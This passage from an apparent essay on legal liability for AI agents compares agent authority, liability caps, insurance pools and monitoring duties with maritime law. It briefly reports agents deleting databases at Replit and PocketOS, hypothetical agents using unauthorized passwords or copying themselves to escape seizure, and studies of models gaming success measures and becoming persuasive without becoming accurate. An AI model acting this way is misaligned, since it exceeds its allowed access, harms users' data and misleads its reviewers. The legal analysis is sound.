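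No published experiment appears to test whether ratifying an agent's overreach leads to more of it, but there is evidence for parts of the process. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whom Kolt cites, found that more capable agents often scored higher on a badly chosen measure of success while doing worse at the real task. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on human approval became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. After this training, people reviewing the models' answers under time pressure accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Those models are old now, but the experiment shows how both objections can combine, since hurried reviewers approve bad work and training on their approval produces work that is harder to review.

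Approval can also be extended without any training, as when Anthropic's classifier treated one approval as covering a later act. Developers may loosen the rules as they gain confidence. According to Kolt, the developers of AutoGPT, an early agent that had to ask for consent, planned from the start to require consent for fewer actions over time. This may be reasonable if the agent has proved reliable, but a high approval rate does not show that it has.

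The user therefore needs to decide separately whether to keep the result and whether the agent should have acted. A company could let the user accept a successful shortcut but still record it as a violation and exclude it from the examples of good work used for training. Judges likewise assessed a shipmaster's decision separately from its outcome.

### What an outsider should check

A lender had to inquire into a shipmaster's authority before relying on it, and a seller dealing with an AI agent is in a similar position. Human agents have a reason to make this inquiry easier, because an agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else becomes personally liable on the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that the law thus encourages disclosure without requiring it. Personal liability doesn't deter software, so a seller needs another way to learn whom an AI agent is acting for.

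When an agent logs in with its user's password, the seller can't tell the agent from the user, and so can't check what the agent is allowed to do. In January 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed giving agents their own credentials, based on the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third records what the user allows the agent to do. A website could check all three before accepting an order, and the user could cancel the agent's permission without changing passwords.

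Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. A user who is present signs the exact basket before the agent pays. Users who will be away instead sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy only within them. The signed basket is a staged approval, while the signed conditions give the agent authority beforehand, much like an owner's letter of instructions to a master.

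Blycha and colleagues argue that, under current technical standards, these credentials can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. For example, an employee could give an agent valid access to a company account that he has no authority to spend from. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and checking the agent's legal authority whenever it acts. They say the system still needs to be tested in practice.

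Credentials could also remove the incentive that the *Woodland* case gave lenders not to read an owner's instructions. If a website can check an agent's limits automatically in less than a second, there is little reason to protect a seller who chooses not to check. A seller who checks the limits and stays within them should be able to rely on them, even if the user privately told the agent something else.

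An order outside those limits needs the user's confirmation through a separate channel, however urgent the agent makes it sound. If the user doesn't answer, the seller can refuse the order or accept it and risk the user rejecting it later. A seller who expected to lose goods costing £100 one time in ten would have to charge about £111 to break even. Bottomry lenders likewise charged more to cover the risk of shipwreck.

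## Should liability for AI agents be capped?

A cap on liability for AI agents is hard to defend unless victims get something in return, such as insurance that is certain to pay up to the cap. Shipping law has two other arrangements that people easily confuse with a cap. One is a fund, money the owner sets aside in advance to pay for accidents. The other is a claim against the ship itself, which lets a court seize it to pay for harm, whoever owns it.

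Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage to a stranger's business, the owner is legally responsible, and the agent's own account holds $5,000. The stranger could recover roughly these amounts:

| | Solvent owner | Bankrupt owner | Owner nobody can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $1,000,000 | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Cap of $100,000 | $100,000 | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Fund of $100,000, no cap | $1,000,000 | About $100,000 | $100,000 |
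| Cap and fund of $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Claim against the agent's account | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The US Act of 1851 combines a cap on the shipowner's liability with a fund for victims, because an owner who wants the cap has to put up security for the value of the ship. Either measure alone would help only one side.

### Arresting a ship, and arresting an agent

Someone with a claim against a ship, such as an unpaid shipwright or the owner of a vessel it damaged, can ask a court to arrest it. An officer of the court takes custody of the ship, and it cannot sail. The owner usually appears and deposits money or a guarantee, and the court releases the ship while the case continues. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds. The claimant only has to find the ship, which is much easier than finding an owner behind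 a chain of shell companies.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its money or order the "arrest" of its core software. The paper also suggests requiring agents to have a registration certificate to do business. A court could cancel the certificate of an agent that caused harm, and other agents and the suppliers of AI models would then refuse to deal with it.

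The most serious practical objection is that software can copy itself. A ship held in port cannot trade elsewhere, but a program may be running somewhere else under a new name before the court order arrives. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a "phoenix company", which carries on a failed company's business without its debts. It suggests remedies including permanent identities, deposits and a record of which agent created which. These might work on an agent that needs a bank account and a rented model, but they would probably do little about one that runs a downloaded model and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

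Seizing an agent could also hurt bystanders. Other businesses may come to depend on an agent so heavily that it becomes, like some banks, too big to fail. Arresting a ship delays the cargo aboard, but thousands of people could be paid late if an agent that runs payrolls were seized.

Lawyers object to treating a ship or an AI agent as the wrongdoer, but a court could freeze an agent's account without giving the agent legal responsibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a suit against an object is a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. When the United States sued 422 casks of wine in 1828, for example, nobody held the casks responsible. *Will the smart ship also be the liable ship?* (Stones, 2017) concludes that even a ship that steers itself could not be the liable party, because international maritime law rests on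 the owner's liability.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a person or company as its sponsor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* doubts that this would be enough, because sponsors can die, hide, or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. The law could deal with the last problem by making sponsors liable whether or not the harm was foreseeable. The risk that sponsors will die or hide is a good reason to require a deposit, which would still be available to pay claims. Seizure is also meant for cases where no responsible person can be found, and these still seem rare. The agents that wiped databases at Replit and PocketOS, for example, had identifiable users.

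### What should set the size of the cap?

A ship has a market value and a tonnage, but an AI agent has no good equivalent of either. A user's agent is often just a set of instructions and a subscription to somebody else's model. Nobody would buy it, so a fund based on its value could be even smaller than the *Titanic*'s. The model itself may be worth billions, but the user doesn't own it. Model size is a poor guide to potential harm, since a small model with a company's bank password can do more damage than a large one that can only read web pages.

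For some agents, the money their owner trusts them with is a better measure. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the law capped the owner's liability at its value. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a "digital peculium", meaning registered capital or insurance that covers the damage an agent might do. This suits an agent that buys things, because a user who gives it £500 knows how much he can lose, and sellers can decide how far to trust it if they can check the balance.

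A liability cap based on an agent's budget works badly for accidents, because an agent can cause harm without spending money, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted a database. For accidents, the cap should depend on what the agent can access, such as customer records or other people's money.

A cap also needs a rule for counting accidents. The shipping convention applies its cap separately to each "distinct occasion", as Carey (2024) explains in *Pushing the limits*, a paper on how limitation would apply to autonomous ships. Judges can find this test very hard to apply. In 2008 the container ship *APL Sydney* dragged its anchor in a gale off Australia and ruptured a gas pipeline. Six minutes later the crew put the engine astern, which bent the pipe until a piece broke off. The judge heard nearly four weeks of complex evidence before deciding that there had been two occasions and therefore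 two caps.

How the law counts accidents matters even more for software. Suppose one bug makes 1,000 copies of an agent each do $50,000 of damage, and the law caps liability at $1 million per accident. The victims recover in full if each copy's damage is a separate accident, but if it is all one accident, they share $1 million and recover only 2% of their losses. Carey considers a similar case, in which a bug at one control centre runs two ships aground. She thinks each grounding would logically be a separate occasion, because the convention attaches its cap to the ship, but its drafters did not have such cases in mind. A cap for AI agents should specify whether damage from a shared bug counts as one accident or many.

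### Fixed sums and pooled cover

If the cap is a fixed sum, nobody has to value the agent. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, who would have had to carry insurance and pay for harm even without proof of fault. The Parliament suggested caps of €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of the system, so the families of ten people killed together would have shared at most €2 million. The Commission did not take up these caps.

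Fixed sums can also become outdated. In July 2020 the *Wakashio*, a bulk carrier, ran onto a reef off Mauritius and spilt about 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil. According to Carey, the ship had compulsory insurance for up to 46.5 million special drawing rights, the unit the shipping convention uses. But Mauritius had accepted only the original 1976 limits, which came to 13 million. The owners asked a Mauritian court to limit the claims to about $16.6 million. The old limits therefore made more than two-thirds of the insurance unavailable to claimants.

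Compulsory insurance only works if somebody will sell it, and shipowners once had trouble finding cover for harm to other people. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes how they began in 1855 to form mutual clubs, whose members insure one another. Twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and can call on their members for money to meet a claim of about $9 billion. A shipowner who ignores a club's safety rules may pay more or lose cover.

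Afroze wants similar pools for AI in finance, health care and employment. Companies would have to join if, for example, they used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Victims would not have to prove fault, but a pool could recover its money from a member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules.

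American nuclear power has a larger pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, whichever operator had the accident. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability. The system works because the cost is spread over more than ninety reactors. If five large AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe about $3.2 billion.

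Pools also depend on accidents happening to a few members at a time. If all the members used the same flawed AI model, they might all need money on the same day. Carey puts the loss from ten accidents like those of the *Wakashio* or the *Dali* at more than $40 billion.

### Law and insurance in late 2026

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go much further than a cap. Filed by a state senator in February 2026, it would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The threshold for a critical harm is death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s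 latest battleground*.

Oddly, a merely careless developer might then owe $900 million for damage of that amount but nothing for damage of $1.1 billion. The shipping convention also includes a test of intention and recklessness, but a shipowner who passes it still has to pay claims up to the cap.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not normally depend on the company's state of mind. The bill was still in committee in late March. In July, Illinois enacted a different law, which requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

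In Washington, most of the recent proposals would add to liability:

- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one harms them (Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).
- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
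- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Senate negotiators want developers to have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. Their draft would also override state AI laws, but they had published no text by mid-September (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

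Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who should pay.

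The European Union has also moved away from caps. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if nobody proves they were careless. The old directive let countries set a cap of €70 million or more on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, and the new one removes that option. Only individuals can claim under the new directive, and not for data they use professionally, so a company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

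Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Afroze reports that W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims from any use or development of AI in several kinds of business policy, and that AIG and Great American followed. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb offer specialised AI cover, but Afroze calls this market fragmented and costly. General liability insurance often excludes software services, and cyber insurance usually covers data breaches but not an agent's decisions. A business whose agent deletes a customer's records could therefore have no cover.

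Insurers have good reason to hesitate to cover AI agents, because past losses are of little use in predicting losses from agents that change every few months. A cap would limit how much an insurer could lose on one accident, but the insurer would still have to estimate how often accidents happen.

### Whose fault breaks the cap when software steers?

Claimants can break the shipping convention's cap only by proving that the owner personally intended the loss or was knowingly reckless. Carey, writing in 2024, counted only two successful challenges. In one, a fishing boat's owner, who was also its skipper, set a course against the traffic in a Channel shipping lane, left an unqualified 17-year-old on watch, and went below and fell asleep. In the other, the owner had arranged for his ship to sink.

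The test will be even harder to meet when software is steering. Carey points out that nobody can currently show an AI system meant to cause a loss, and the claimant would in any case have to prove what the owner knew. Under a resolution IMO member states adopted in 2021, the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant to the test. If software replaces the master, its mistakes presumably won't count either, though Carey says the law still has to clarify whose acts count as the shipowner's.

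A claimant may therefore do better to sue the software supplier, whose liability is not capped. The convention protects people who own, charter, manage or operate a ship, and anyone for whose acts they are responsible. Carey argues that a supplier belongs to neither group. A company that runs a remote control centre may also be unprotected, because the English Court of Appeal held in *The Stema Barge II* (2021) that an operator must have some management and control of the vessel, beyond working its machinery.

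Similarly, if legislators capped only what users of AI agents owe, victims would sue developers instead. That could be good, because a developer can correct a flaw in every copy of a model, while a user can often do little more than switch the agent off. But a supplier with unlimited liability might go bankrupt after a fault that affected a whole fleet. Carey would therefore extend the cap to control centres, arguing that victims are better off with a limited claim that someone can pay than an unlimited one against an insolvent company.

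This argument depends on the size of the cap. If a developer could pay $20 billion, a cap of $1 billion would save the developer money but would not protect its victims from its insolvency.

A cap on liability is fairer if victims no longer have to prove fault. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) sets out the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer's case for strict liability for autonomous ships. Soyer argues that dividing the blame among everyone behind a complex program would take too much time and money. If a system has learned to do something its designer never intended, the usual way of assigning fault hardly works. For spilt fuel oil, shipowners already pay without proof of fault and must carry insurance, and in exchange the law caps the amount.

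### What a cap does to care

As with ships, the best argument for a cap is that it could make insurance available. A cap might also make a small firm more willing to use an agent, since one mistake could not ruin the firm. It could plausibly make the firm more willing to admit a mistake too, but this is uncertain because an admission can also be evidence that the firm knew about a danger.

The main drawback of a cap is that it weakens the owner's reason to take care. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent. It prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if the owner's liability is capped at $1 million, the safeguard saves the owner only $10,000 a year, and the owner will not buy it unless an insurer or the law requires it. The victims, who had no say in the decision, bear most of the extra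 risk.

Distance is a much weaker excuse for the owner of an AI agent than it was for shipowners in 1733, because a company can record every command its agent runs. Recording a command does not stop it, but the owner can check beforehand what the agent can access.

### Would owners stop looking?

If an owner loses the cap by knowing about a danger, he has a reason not to find out. Carey's account of the *MSC Rosa M*, a container ship that nearly capsized, shows how far the shipping convention allows this. The claimants relied on "shut-eye" knowledge, meaning that someone suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. The judge held that this was not actual knowledge, so the cap still applied.

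Two companies' agents might both start using passwords they are not authorized to use. The first company discovers this in its logs but takes a week to fix it, and on the third day an agent destroys a customer's data. The second company keeps no logs and has the same accident. If losing the liability cap depends on actual knowledge, the first company is more likely to lose it, even though it took more care.

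A duty to monitor would correct much of this, because an owner would lose the cap for failing to monitor. The older English rule worked this way. In the case of the *Lady Gwendolen*, a ship owned by the Guinness brewery hit an anchored vessel in thick fog on the Mersey. The master had the radar on but was not paying attention to it. The owners had never told him how to use it in fog or shown him the government's notice on the subject. The courts refused them the cap because their ignorance of how he navigated was itself a fault. American law still applies a similar test.

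The duty has to be specific, or a company will meet it by collecting logs that nobody reads. It could require the company to test what an agent can reach before switching it on, to send serious alerts to a named person, and to act on those alerts within a fixed time. A company that finds a problem and deals with it within that time should keep its liability cap even if an accident happens first, so that looking for problems is always safer for the company than not looking.

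This makes the cap less certain, because every serious accident could lead to an argument about whether the owner had monitored the agent well enough, and insurers will dislike that. The compulsory insurance should therefore pay victims up to the cap whatever the owner did, leaving the court to decide only whether the owner owes more. The duty to monitor should fall mainly on the companies that run agents, since they can audit the logs and someone using an agent to book a holiday cannot sensibly do so.
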